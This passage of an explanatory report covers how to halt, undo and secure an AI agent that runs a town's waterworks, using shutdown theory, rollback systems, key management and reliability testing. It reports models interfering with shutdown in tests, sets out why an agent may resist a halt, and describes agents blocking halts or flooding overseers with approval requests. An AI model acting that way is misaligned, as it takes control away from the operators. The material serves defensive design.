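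OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. It checked records of the incident with the automatic reviewer it already uses in customer products, which flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests better monitoring could have helped, but OpenAI ran the check itself and already knew the records contained an attack. A live system would also have to avoid stopping legitimate tests, in which agents are supposed to attack simulated targets.

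### Why an agent might resist a halt

The controls described so far don't depend on what an agent is trying to achieve, but they are more likely to keep working if the agent has no reason to get round them. Almost any goal can provide such a reason, because an agent that has been switched off can't finish its task, whether that is filling a tank or anything else.

Models have sometimes interfered with shutdown in tests, but researchers contrived the situations, so the results don't measure how often this happens in real use. Theorists have studied when an agent has an incentive to resist shutdown and how designers might remove it. In their work, "preference" means a pattern in an agent's choices and doesn't imply feelings.

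### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the waterworks agent is considering flushing the pipes at night. It estimates an 80% chance that this is worth 10 to the town and a 20% chance that it does damage worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the operator always judges correctly, the expected values are:

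- Act: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switch off: 0
- Let the operator decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The agent does best by leaving the off switch in the operator's hands, because she blocks the flushing only when it would do damage. With *U* for the uncertain value of acting and *E* for an average over the agent's beliefs, the general result is

*E*[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(*E*[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of letting a perfectly rational person decide. It can never be lower than the value of the best choice the agent could make on its own.

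The incentive weakens if the operator makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, letting her decide is worth 8 − 12*e*, so *e* must be below one third for this to be better than acting. The incentive also weakens as the agent grows more confident. If the agent is 99% sure that flushing is beneficial, acting is worth 9.7 and letting her decide is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. She would then have to be wrong less than about 2% of the time for letting her decide to be better.

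The main objection is that a faulty agent may be confident and wrong. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that errors in how programmers specify the agent's possible goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The model also assumes that the agent aims to serve the person, which developers can't yet verify.

### Interruptions during learning

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) deals with *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards. If an operator often interrupts the agent in the same situation, it may learn to avoid that situation.

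Suppose filling the tank at night earns a reward of 10 and filling it by day earns 6. The operator interrupts half of the night fillings, and an interrupted filling earns nothing. An algorithm that learns from the actions taken will value night filling at 5 on average. Because of the interruptions, the agent will learn to prefer filling the tank by day.

A second kind of algorithm values each situation by the best action available there, even if the operator forced a different one. It still values night filling at 10, so the interruptions don't change its plans. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a common algorithm of this kind, is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa, another common algorithm, is not safely interruptible because it learns from the actions actually taken, but they showed how to modify it so that it is.

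The proof treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. If the algorithm instead records the interruption as an event in the world that ends its rewards, the agent can learn to avoid being interrupted. The agent also needs enough uninterrupted experience to learn the task.

The Q-learning result covers only what an agent learns from past interruptions. An agent that can plan may work out that a halt would prevent it from finishing its task, even if nobody has ever interrupted it. Developers also commonly train language models with other algorithms, so they can't assume that the result applies to those models.

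### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2025) addresses how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they must give something up to do so.

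One important condition is *completeness*, which means that the agent ranks every pair of outcomes, either preferring one or treating them as exactly equal. Suppose an agent treats a halt tonight as exactly equal to finishing the night's pumping at a cost of $100. If it prefers lower costs, it must also prefer finishing at $90 to the halt, and the halt to finishing at $110, so it is indifferent at only one cost. An agent has to distinguish such costs to be much use, so a useful agent will nearly always have a preference about whether someone presses the button.

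An agent that gives more weight to future rewards has a stronger incentive to prevent a halt. Suppose an agent gains 10 units for every hour it runs. If it gives each future hour half the weight of the one before, all its future hours together are worth 10 units now (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …). If each hour gets 99% of the weight of the one before, they are worth 990. The second agent is better suited to long-term planning, but it would also give up far more now to prevent a halt.

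Thornley has proposed giving up completeness. An agent could prefer the cheaper of two ways to finish the night's work but have no preference between finishing and halting earlier, even if the cost changed slightly. It would then have no reason to spend resources on influencing the button. It remains uncertain whether developers can train a capable agent to have such preferences and to keep them in unfamiliar situations.

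The main objection to applying the theorems today is that they concern agents with consistent preferences. A language model may choose differently when someone rewords the question, so the theorems can't predict whether a particular model will resist. They are more useful as a warning to designers who want to make agents more consistent and patient.

An agent that is indifferent to being halted may still leave delegated work running. If the operator ends its program at 02:10, the agent has no reason to resist, but it may have no reason to cancel the 02:30 pump job either. Designers would have to make cancelling delegated work part of the shutdown, and give the operator a way to cancel it if the agent doesn't.

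## Reversing what has been done

Suppose the operator has stopped the waterworks agent, its helpers and the 02:30 job. The chlorine helper B ordered is still on its way, the pump motors keep the settings helper C gave them, and any water that overflowed is still in the street. The halt reverses none of this, just as Knight Capital still owned its unwanted shares after its router stopped trading.

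Some of a system's actions are still taking effect when it halts. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. The business then has to find out whether the payment is complete or someone can still stop it.

### What people can restore, offset or only live with

| Class | At the waterworks | Elsewhere | What a reversal achieves |
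|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | A changed motor setting | An edited file with a backup | The earlier state returns exactly |
| Offsettable | A chlorine order | A hotel booking | A second action makes up for the first, often at a cost |
| Final | Water in the street | A sent email | Nothing undoes it, though people can apologise, clean up or pay |

A single task can combine these classes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a holiday. It can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot recall the confirmation email.

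An action's class depends on who is trying to reverse it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if the program running the agent can restore the earlier state without outside help. Deleting a file from another company's storage therefore doesn't count as reversible, even if that company keeps a backup. The class can also change over time. The utility may be able to cancel the chlorine order for free until the lorry leaves, and for a fee after that.

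*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always cut an agent's context, the text the agent works from, back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the agent's changes to the outside world. For example, deleting the chlorine order from the context doesn't cancel the delivery.

### Snapshots and undo logs

A *snapshot* is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it reverses every later change to that system, which is useful when nobody knows what the agent did, but also discards legitimate work, as Replit's rollback does. Suppose the utility copies its billing database at midnight, the agent corrupts 50 customer records at 02:00, and clerks enter 400 meter readings before anyone notices the corruption at noon. Restoring the midnight copy repairs the 50 records but loses the 400 readings.

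Restoring an agent from a snapshot can also make it repeat actions, such as ordering chlorine, because it loses its record of what it did after the snapshot. The review *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent studies found this problem in systems that don't record which actions have already reached the outside world.

An *undo log* records the old value of each item before a change, so staff can reverse the agent's changes without touching anyone else's. They have to undo the most recent change first. Suppose the agent raised a pump's speed limit from 50 to 60 and then from 60 to 70. Undoing the later change first returns the limit to 60 and then to the original 50. In the opposite order, the limit ends at 60, a value the agent set.

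Suppose an agent changed a limit from 50 to 70, and an engineer has since set it to 55. Restoring 50 would erase her correction. A safer undo first checks that the limit is still 70 and refers any mismatch to a person. That check can't detect whether someone relied on the value without changing it, such as a manager who ordered a bigger motor because the limit was 70. *DART* (2026) similarly distinguishes a rollback that is mechanically possible from one that is valid given what the data means.

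### Compensating transactions

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a way to handle long database operations that would otherwise hold up other users. Programmers divide the operation into steps, T₁, T₂ and so on, and write a *compensating transaction*, C₁, C₂ and so on, to offset each one. If the fourth step fails, the database runs

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

If a step fails, compensating transactions make up for the steps that succeeded. Other users can work with the data between steps, so they may act on a result that compensation later reverses. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* calls their work "dependent transactions" and describes compensation meant to leave it intact. The database ends in a consistent state, which may differ from the one it would have reached if the reversed steps had never run.

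Suppose the agent wrongly credits $100 to a customer whose balance was zero, and she uses $80 of it to pay her water bill. The utility could cancel the payment and leave her with an overdue bill. Alternatively, it could take back the remaining $20, leave the bill paid and record that she owes $80.

The compensating transaction can itself go wrong. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost. In one example, an agent charges a customer $1,200, receives no confirmation and charges her again. With two small language models and simple retrying, 53% of 960 trials produced a duplicate effect. Similarly, an operator who resends a refund after losing the confirmation may pay the customer twice.

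A unique reference number on each request lets the receiving system ignore repeats. In the test, these numbers prevented every duplicate at the three services that checked them. But 45% of trials across all twelve services produced duplicates, because half the services had no protection against repeats. The operator should therefore look up the refund in the bank's records before sending it again.

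### A 60-minute hold on payments

A *holding period* delays an action's outside effect so that people can still cancel it. Suppose a faulty agent issues 200 payments an hour and the payment system holds each one for 60 minutes. If the operator halts the agent after *t* hours and each hold lasts *h* hours, then

payments gone = 200 × max(0, *t* − *h*)

payments still held = 200 × min(*t*, *h*)

| Halt after | Issued | Gone | Recoverable |
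|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 133 | 0 | 133 |
| 90 minutes | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 hours | 600 | 400 | 200 |

The hold never protects more than the last hour's payments, so it's still necessary to detect the fault quickly. The halt also has to freeze the queue. If the halt comes after 90 minutes and stops only the agent, the remaining 200 payments keep leaving at ten every three minutes and are all gone an hour later. TechTarget describes a "session quarantine" that can suspend a queue of transactions without crashing the agent.

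The hold costs honest users money every day, whether or not a fault occurs. If the agent works eight hours a day for 250 days a year, 400,000 payments arrive an hour late. If each delay costs the recipient five cents on average, the total is $20,000 a year. If payments average $500 and nobody can recover them once they are sent, the hold saves $100,000 in a 90-minute fault. The hold is then worth having if such a fault occurs more than once every five years.

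Some delays cost much more than the five-cent average. A worker whose wages arrive an hour late may miss a rent deadline, and a supplier may refuse to release urgent goods until the money arrives. The utility could hold only payments to new recipients. If these payments make up a tenth of the total, the yearly cost falls to about $2,000, but the hold would no longer catch an agent that pays regular suppliers twice.

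### The order of recovery

After a halt at 90 minutes, staff have 200 held payments and 100 completed ones to deal with, and some of the 300 may be genuine. They should work in this order:

1. **Halt** the agent and freeze the payment queue.
2. **Preserve the evidence** by copying the logs, the database and the queue before changing anything.
3. **Establish what happened** from the bank's ledger and the queue itself, since the agent's own summary may be wrong.
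4. **Choose what to reverse**, payment by payment. Staff can cancel a wrong payment that is still in the queue, but have to ask for a completed one back.
5. **Authorise** the list of reversals.
6. **Check** the ledger afterwards to confirm that each reversal happened once and that nothing else changed.
7. **Resume** operation.

A repair that starts too early can destroy what a later step needs. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task in which a software project's history contains leaked passwords and keys, and coworkers' lost work survives only in old versions that no current branch refers to. Removing the leaked material means discarding old versions, so an agent that cleans up before recovering the work destroys it permanently.

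People may also disagree about which repair is best. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons of plans for repairing harm caused by an agent. People tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.15. Before an incident, while there is time to argue about it, the utility should therefore name the person who will choose the repair.

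Before restarting the agent, staff also need to look for unfinished transactions and scheduled work. Gulf News warns that restarting too soon could allow unresolved problems to continue. Staff can release genuine payments from the queue as soon as they have checked them, without waiting for the agent to restart.

### Why a reversal needs more authority than a halt

A halt takes the system to a safe state that its designers chose in advance, whereas a reversal is a new action that can itself do harm. A forged halt command can delay 200 payments, but a forged reversal can take money back from people who were owed it.

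Reversing an action also requires stronger evidence than stopping the system. Under the earlier cost formula, a 1% chance of a flood justified stopping the pumps. If taking back a correct payment and leaving a wrong one in place each do $500 of harm, the chance that a payment is wrong must reach 500 / (500 + 500), or 50%, to justify taking it back. Staff have to apply this threshold to each payment separately.

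A halt can safely cover everything the agent controls, but a reversal should cover only the payments on an approved list, because an order to "reverse everything since midnight" would also reverse genuine payments. The signed command should list each payment's number and amount, and give each reversal its own reference number so that a repeated command has no effect.

The utility could require one person to prepare the list and another to sign it. The delay matters little for payments in a frozen queue. It matters more for completed payments because the recipient may spend the money, so staff should deal with those first.

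### Undo systems for AI agents

Few AI agents have any undo feature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and fewer still could reverse outside effects such as payments. *ChronoMem* (2026), for example, lets a user restore an earlier version of an agent's long-term memory but does not try to reverse what the agent did in other services.

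Other researchers have adapted the saga method. According to *POLAR* (2026), a 2025 system called SagaLLM prepares compensating actions while it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. A later system, STRATUS, has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and undoes them in reverse order.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes snapshots of an agent's files and running programs, and keeps an undo log of the agent's changes to a remote database. The software refuses any remote request it can't compensate for, so an agent that could make remote requests only through it could not send an ordinary email.

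AgentRewind restores the agent's files and context together, and adds a note about what went wrong in the abandoned attempt. Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails, but holds irreversible ones, such as sending emails, until the whole task is ready to be finalized.

| System | Test | Result | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planarian | 50 database tasks, with a snapshot after each request and a rollback | About 3% more time | Changes to remote services other than SQL databases, the only kind its prototype handles |
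| AgentRewind | 82 engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4 | Success rose from 62.2% to 87.8% | Network requests, calls to outside services and anything else outside the agent's working folder |
| Atomix | 500 attempts to send an email from a task that later failed or lost its approval | No email left, compared with 400 under compensation alone | Emails it has already released, and actions that bypass it |

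Planarian's result measures the overhead of taking snapshots and rolling back. It assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which would rarely be true of a busy billing database. In the AgentRewind test, a checking program showed the agent the first requirement it had failed, and ordinary work seldom provides such clear feedback. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but left the files unchanged, the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding.

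Atomix depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately labelled the emails as reversible, 300 of the 500 were sent. Atomix also doesn't check whether a message is right unless someone adds that check, so it will still send a wrong email if the task finishes normally. *Cordon* (2026) holds back outside effects in a similar way and no longer treats them as recoverable once released.

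An operator might instead ask the agent to repair its own mistake. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this with 129 saved states in which an agent had just made an error. Twelve models continued from these states with different amounts of help. A recovery counted as full only if the model corrected the error, finished the task, left protected data intact and, where there was a simulated user, told the user about the error.

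The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, managed this in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Most models did almost no better when told where the error was. Finishing the task was also poor evidence of a repair, since in one group of tests 40 of the 84 runs that finished it left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment.

Dokme and colleagues examined 30 task records step by step, and in nine of them could identify the exact point at which repair became impossible. In all nine, that point was the mistaken action itself, so only a control that acted beforehand, such as a holding period or a required approval, could have helped in those cases.

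## Guarding the keys and the channel against compromise

Signed halts, leases and approved reversals protect the waterworks only while the utility controls the equipment that checks them. An attacker who wants to flood the town therefore has a reason to attack the halt channel as well as the pumps. A faulty agent with permission to maintain the utility's computers may also lock the operator out unintentionally, by replacing an expiring password or updating the cabinet's software.

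| Threat | Result at the waterworks | Main defences | What they cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a halt | The pumps keep running | A second link, a lease, a local button | Extra equipment, and false halts when a link fails |
| Forging a halt | The agent loses the pumps for no reason | Signatures, keys kept in hardware, quick revocation | A lost card or failed check can delay a genuine halt |
| Forging a resume | A faulty agent gets the pumps back | Several signatures, a fresh challenge | Restarts take longer |
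| Changing the enforcement point | Genuine halts have no effect | A separate network, separate staff, signed updates, a physical switch | Site visits and slower repairs |

False displays are a related threat, because an operator who sees a normal tank level won't send a halt command. Changing the enforcement point is the most serious of the four threats, because it defeats every valid command and may go unnoticed until someone needs to stop the pumps.

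### The Triton attack

Many process plants have a *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors and controllers that shuts the process down safely when the ordinary controls fail. In 2017 attackers put malware called Triton into one of these systems at what MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes as a Saudi petrochemical refinery.

According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the company's office and plant networks until they reached the safety system. Their malware gave them complete remote control of it, so they could have prevented a shutdown when the plant needed one.

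The attackers failed because the malware had bugs. In August 2017 several safety controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant went into its safe state automatically. Investigators looking into the shutdown found the malware. The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that older versions were still in use.

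The plant had separate safety controllers, but they were not independent because the attackers could reach them from the other networks. The fail-safe design worked when the attackers' programming errors triggered it, but malware without those errors might not have triggered it.

Designers can look for similar weaknesses by listing everything the enforcement point depends on and checking what else depends on each item. At the waterworks, the agent's server and the cabinet might have separate networks and passwords, but a technician may configure both from one laptop. Malware on that laptop could then disable both the agent's limits and the halt.

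The FBI recommends that plants keep safety systems on isolated networks and their controllers in locked cabinets. Computers that configure the controllers should never connect to any other network. Where other software needs data from the safety system, the FBI recommends a one-way link.

It also recommends an alarm that alerts operators whenever the physical key switch on this type of controller is in the "program" position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key and keep it secure. The waterworks' cabinet could have a similar switch, so that nobody could change its software without someone standing at the cabinet.

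Isolation tends to weaken over time. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* warns that people can bridge a gap between networks or misconfigure the equipment that separates them. (*Operational technology* is computing equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, and *zero trust* means that a device gets no privileges just for being on the internal network.) CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buying guide written with partner agencies, reports that accidental breaks in separation are common. It advises utilities to choose products that are designed as if an attacker were already on the network and that can ignore commands that would create a known danger. The cabinet could, for example, refuse a software update while the agent is running pumps.

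### Separate administrators and credentials

An administrator who can change both the agent and the cabinet can defeat the override alone, and so can anyone who steals that administrator's password. The utility should therefore assign the agent and the cabinet to different administrators with separate accounts.

In its zero-trust guide, CISA advises against connecting the office network's identity system, which decides who may log in, to the plant's. If the utility uses one login server for everything, an attacker who takes it over can create a valid account on any machine. CISA and its partners also recommend that logs distinguish an AI system from ordinary machines and users. The logs would then show whether a person or the agent changed a setting.

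Separate accounts are awkward for a small utility, which may have only one technician. It could have its technician manage the agent and pay a neighbouring utility's engineer to manage the cabinet. This slows repairs, but a second person who understands the cabinet is available when the technician is on holiday.

Strict access rules can also keep out the person who needs to act. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests short-lived emergency accounts that leave a detailed record. An emergency account should let its user halt the pumps or repair the cabinet but not restart the agent, because people could then easily use it to bypass the stricter rules for resuming.

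### Storing, replacing and revoking keys

Anyone who can read a private key stored in an ordinary computer file can copy it without leaving a trace. A smart card keeps the key in a chip that produces signatures but never releases the key. A thief has to take the card and learn its PIN, and the owner will probably notice the card is missing.

A card doesn't show the operator what she is signing. If malware has taken over the control-room computer, the screen could display a halt while the card signs a resume. A signing device with its own screen and button lets the operator read the command before she approves it. Such devices cost more than plain cards, so the utility might use them only for commands that restart the agent or change the cabinet.

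Staff should replace a key by adding the new one to the cabinet, testing it with a command that has no effect, and only then removing the old one. If they removed the old key first, a typing mistake could leave the operator with no valid key.

When somebody loses a card, the control room has to tell every cabinet to stop accepting the card's key. Some cabinets may miss the message, so the control room should repeat it until each one confirms it, and assume that any cabinet that hasn't confirmed still accepts the lost key.

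An expiry date limits how long an unreachable cabinet will trust a stolen key, but it can also block a genuine halt. Many systems put the date in a *certificate*, a signed record that links a public key to its holder. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes CISA interviews in which plant operators worried that expired certificates would cause equipment to drop critical safety messages. It also reports that field staff manage the devices and security staff manage the certificates, but neither group is fully responsible for renewing the certificates.

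CISA's buying guide recommends certificates that "fail loudly" while critical processes continue. To apply this, the cabinet could accept a halt command signed with an expired key and sound an alarm, but reject a resume command signed with the same key. It should reject both if the utility has revoked the key, because a revoked key may have been stolen.

The signature method may need replacing as well as the keys. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) notes that devices have their encryption and signature mechanisms built in. Before buying a cabinet, a utility therefore has to check whether the cabinet can switch to another method later.

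### Software updates

A malicious update could make the cabinet ignore every halt command, so the cabinet needs to check that each update is genuine. The manufacturer can sign updates, and the cabinet can reject any without a valid signature. It should also reject versions older than the one installed, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall genuine software with a known flaw.

The manufacturer's signature doesn't protect the utility if someone steals the manufacturer's key or the manufacturer makes a mistake. One faulty update could then disable every cabinet the manufacturer has sold. The utility can reduce that risk by also requiring its own signature, which it adds only after testing the update on a spare cabinet. CISA's buying guide similarly recommends products that let the owner control when to install updates.

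A physical step adds further protection. According to CISA, American freight railways commonly require anyone changing the safety-critical logic of a trackside controller to press a button on it and enter a password and a changing code. Engineers have to drive to the site, but the button prevents an attacker from changing the logic remotely.

If the utility has 20 pumping stations, updates them four times a year and pays $150 for each visit, the button costs $12,000 a year. It also delays urgent repairs, because one engineer who visits four stations a day needs five days to reach them all. CISA notes that the railways use the procedure only for safety-critical logic. The utility could likewise require visits for the cabinets but not for ordinary sensors.

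### Supplier access and the guidance on AI

Suppliers often want a permanent connection to the equipment they maintain. Anyone who breaks into the supplier can use the same connection, and so can a faulty AI service that the supplier runs.

In their guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI system instead of letting the system connect into the plant. The AI can then analyse the data without giving attackers a permanent way in. They also recommend limiting how far AI may actively control equipment without a person in the loop. An agent that runs six pumps by itself already goes beyond what they recommend.

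The agencies want buyers to settle several points in the contract:

- The supplier should disclose what AI a product contains and where the model runs.
- The operator should control when AI features are on or off.
- The supplier should warn customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- Buyers should ask whether the product can work on site, without constant access to the internet or the supplier's cloud.

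The agencies add that a foreign supplier may have to follow orders from its own government that conflict with the customer's interests. The waterworks faces that risk with any AI model hosted abroad.

The agencies also advise owners to make sure their emergency plans cover AI failure and ways to bypass or replace the AI. All of this guidance is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly cover office computing, so a utility can't yet rely on an established standard for AI in a plant.

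When maintenance needs a connection, the operator could press a button to connect the supplier, and a timer would disconnect the line after two hours. However, the supplier couldn't fix a fault overnight unless someone was awake to press the button.

### Jamming and other ways to block a halt

An attacker may block a halt command by jamming the radio link, or a faulty agent may block it by flooding the network with messages. A second link of a different kind, such as a buried cable, makes it harder to block both at once. The local button doesn't use either link, so blocking them doesn't disable it.

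If the agent's permission to run the pumps depends on a lease, a jammer can cause only false halts. At $20 each, 30 false halts in a night would cost the utility $600. The utility can limit this loss by leaving the float controller in charge after the third lapse until staff find the cause.

An agent can also block a halt by exhausting the operator's attention. Sato considers systems where an agent must ask a person for approval and an attacker could use a compromised agent to send a rapid series of trivial requests. In one example, a purchasing agent asks for 47 confirmations in 90 minutes. After the fortieth, the person spends under three seconds on each one, down from 45. Sato's software then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes so the person can rest.

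An attacker might use that rest to block an important decision. If more than 40% of the requests that tired the person came from a single agent session in the last 15 minutes, the software raises an alarm instead of enforcing the break. A second person must also be available to take over, and the agent must not be able to see the list of people whom the software will contact. For high-value actions, the software must never treat silence as approval. These are proposals in a draft, and the 40% is a rule of thumb. The operator's halt should in any case bypass the queue of requests, so that a flood of them cannot delay it.

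Utilities often leave commands unsigned because protection is expensive. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) says CISA worked with equipment manufacturers and interviewed plant owners to learn what prevents the owners from securing their communications. Help Net Security reports that secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but upgrading a component can cost as much as buying it did. Some protective messages in electrical systems must also arrive within three milliseconds, and operators feared that slow devices could not sign and check them in time.

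CISA advises signing messages broadly, encrypting only where secrecy matters, and giving priority to remote access and software updates. A cheaper option is to put a gateway in front of old equipment to handle the signatures, but this leaves the wiring behind the gateway unprotected. At the waterworks, that wiring should therefore stay inside the locked cabinet.

### Requiring several signatures

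The utility can make a stolen key less useful by requiring more than one signature. Suppose there are five key holders: the night operator, her manager, two engineers and the control room of a neighbouring utility. The cabinet stores all five public keys and a rule for which of them must sign, such as "any three". Each signer signs the same command, and the cabinet counts valid signatures from different keys.

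Suppose each holder is reachable in time with probability 0.8, and each key has a 0.02 chance of theft in a year. If the five are independent, the chance that at least *k* of them are reachable is

the sum, for *i* from *k* to 5, of C(5, *i*) × 0.8*ⁱ* × 0.2⁵⁻*ⁱ*

where C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from five. The same formula with 0.02 and 0.98 gives the chance that a thief obtains at least *k* keys.

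| Signatures required | Enough holders reachable in time | Yearly risk that a thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| Any two | 99.3% | 0.38% |
| Any three | 94.2% | 0.008% |

Requiring three signatures instead of one cuts the risk of misuse by a factor of more than a thousand, but it raises the chance of being unable to send a genuine command from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 17.

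Assuming independence is optimistic in both columns. All five holders may be asleep at 3 a.m., or a storm may cut off all their telephones. If such an event leaves nobody reachable 2% of the time, the one-signature rule fails about 2% of the time instead of 0.03%. The five cards may also come from the same manufacturer. If there is a 0.5% yearly chance that a flaw exposes every key, the risk under the three-signature rule rises from 0.008% to about 0.5%. The utility can reduce these shared risks by buying two makes of card and choosing holders who work different shifts in different buildings. It should also avoid choosing three people who report to the same manager, who might obtain all three signatures with one instruction.

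Replacing keys regularly also lowers the risk. The figures assume that a stolen key stays valid all year. If the utility replaced all five keys every month, a thief would have to steal two in the same month to satisfy the two-signature rule, and the yearly risk would fall from 0.38% to about 0.03%. But staff would have to replace 60 keys a year, and they could make a mistake each time.

Changing the list of keys needs at least as many signatures as the most strictly protected command. If one signature were enough to edit the list, a thief with one key could add two of his own and then sign commands that require three signatures.

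### One signature to halt, three to resume

The right number of signatures depends on which mistake costs more. In the earlier example, a flood costs $200,000 and a needless stop costs $2,000. We assume that the plant needs one remote halt and one restart a year, that a restart delayed for lack of signatures also costs $2,000, and that a missed halt or a forged resume always causes a flood.

| Signatures required | Expected yearly cost for halts | Expected yearly cost for resumes |
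|---|---|---|
| One | $192 forged + $64 missed = $256 | $19,216 forged + $1 delayed = $19,217 |
| Two | $8 forged + $1,344 missed = $1,352 | $768 forged + $13 delayed = $781 |
| Three | Under $1 forged + $11,584 missed = about $11,584 | $16 forged + $116 delayed = $132 |
| Four | Almost nothing forged + $52,544 missed = about $52,544 | Under $1 forged + $525 delayed = about $526 |

Requiring one signature for a halt and three for a resume gives the lowest expected cost. A missed halt costs a hundred times as much as a false one, so the utility should accept a halt from anyone on the list, even though thieves will probably misuse a key at some point. The chance that at least one of the five keys is stolen over ten years is about 64%, a risk that the float controller makes tolerable.

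The common-cause flaw changes the amounts but not this choice, because a 0.5% chance of losing every key adds about $1,000 a year to the cost of resumes whichever rule the utility chooses. The utility can remove this added cost by using different makes of card, but not by requiring more signatures.

### Emergency pauses on blockchains

Blockchain projects use similar rules to protect money. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company controls it. Programs on a blockchain can hold large sums, and many include a pause function that a small group of key holders can trigger during a theft.

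The operators of a blockchain can sometimes pause the whole chain. In October 2022 an attacker exploited a flaw in a service that moved assets to and from BNB Smart Chain and obtained two million BNB tokens, worth about $570 million. The chain's 26 active validators, the operators whose computers approve new entries, suspended it for several hours. The pause kept most of the money from leaving, though the project's team estimated that $100 million to $110 million had already moved to other blockchains.

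The halt also kept people who had nothing to do with the theft from making payments on the chain until the validators restarted it. Critics object that a group able to stop a thief can also stop a political opponent or a competitor, or act under pressure from a government. Many people use blockchains because they don't want to depend on such a group. Supporters reply that the alternative in 2022 was to let the rest of the money leave, and that a group can have the power to pause a chain without the power to take anyone's funds.

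As a compromise, some projects let the power to pause expire, which limits how long it can be misused. Balancer, a trading service, did this with many of its pools of users' money. When thieves took more than $100 million from Balancer in November 2025, its team could pause some pools but couldn't protect many older ones this way because the power had lapsed.

A halt at the waterworks affects far fewer people than a paused blockchain does, because the float controller keeps the town supplied while the agent is stopped. A blockchain has no such backup, so each false halt does much more harm. If a false halt at the waterworks cost $100,000, the expected yearly cost of the one-signature rule would rise to about $9,700, while the two-signature rule would cost about $1,700, so the utility would do better to require two people for a remote halt.

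## Testing whether the equipment and the operator will work

An override can fail without an attacker. The switches in the waterworks' cabinet may stay closed for months while the agent runs the pumps normally. If their contacts weld together during that time, nobody notices until somebody tries to halt the pumps, because normal operation never opens the switches. By contrast, people notice a broken pump within hours because the flow drops.

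Fail-safe design exposes some faults at once. For example, a broken wire releases the spring and stops the motor. The remaining faults are *hidden failures*, which prevent a halt and set off no alarm. Staff can find them only by using the stop on purpose.

### Hidden failures and the test interval

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and staff test the stop every *T* hours and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the stop is out of action is close to zero. It climbs steadily to about λ*T* just before the next test, so its average over the interval is half of that:

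average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* / 2

A *demand* is an occasion when somebody needs the stop. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also defines the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as the average share of time the safety function is out of action.

Suppose the cabinet has 2 hidden failures per million hours. If it is tested yearly, the probability that a halt fails is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088, or about one in 114. Testing monthly reduces this to 0.000002 × 730 / 2 = 0.00073, or about one in 1,370.

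A clean test record is weak evidence that such equipment is reliable. In a worked example at about this failure rate, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that one component passes an average of 56 yearly tests before it fails one. A technician could test the same cabinet for a whole career, never see it fail, and conclude that the tests were a waste of time. With 25 such components, a test fails about every two years, so utilities that pool their results learn much faster.

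According to *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, approximations like this formula hold only for very small failure rates, and the simple version assumes perfect testing and repair. Real tests miss some faults. For example, if staff press the button while the pumps are idle, they learn that the switches move, but not whether the contacts can interrupt a running motor's current.

Suppose the yearly test finds 80% of hidden failures, and the other 20% stay hidden until the utility replaces the cabinet after ten years. The average becomes

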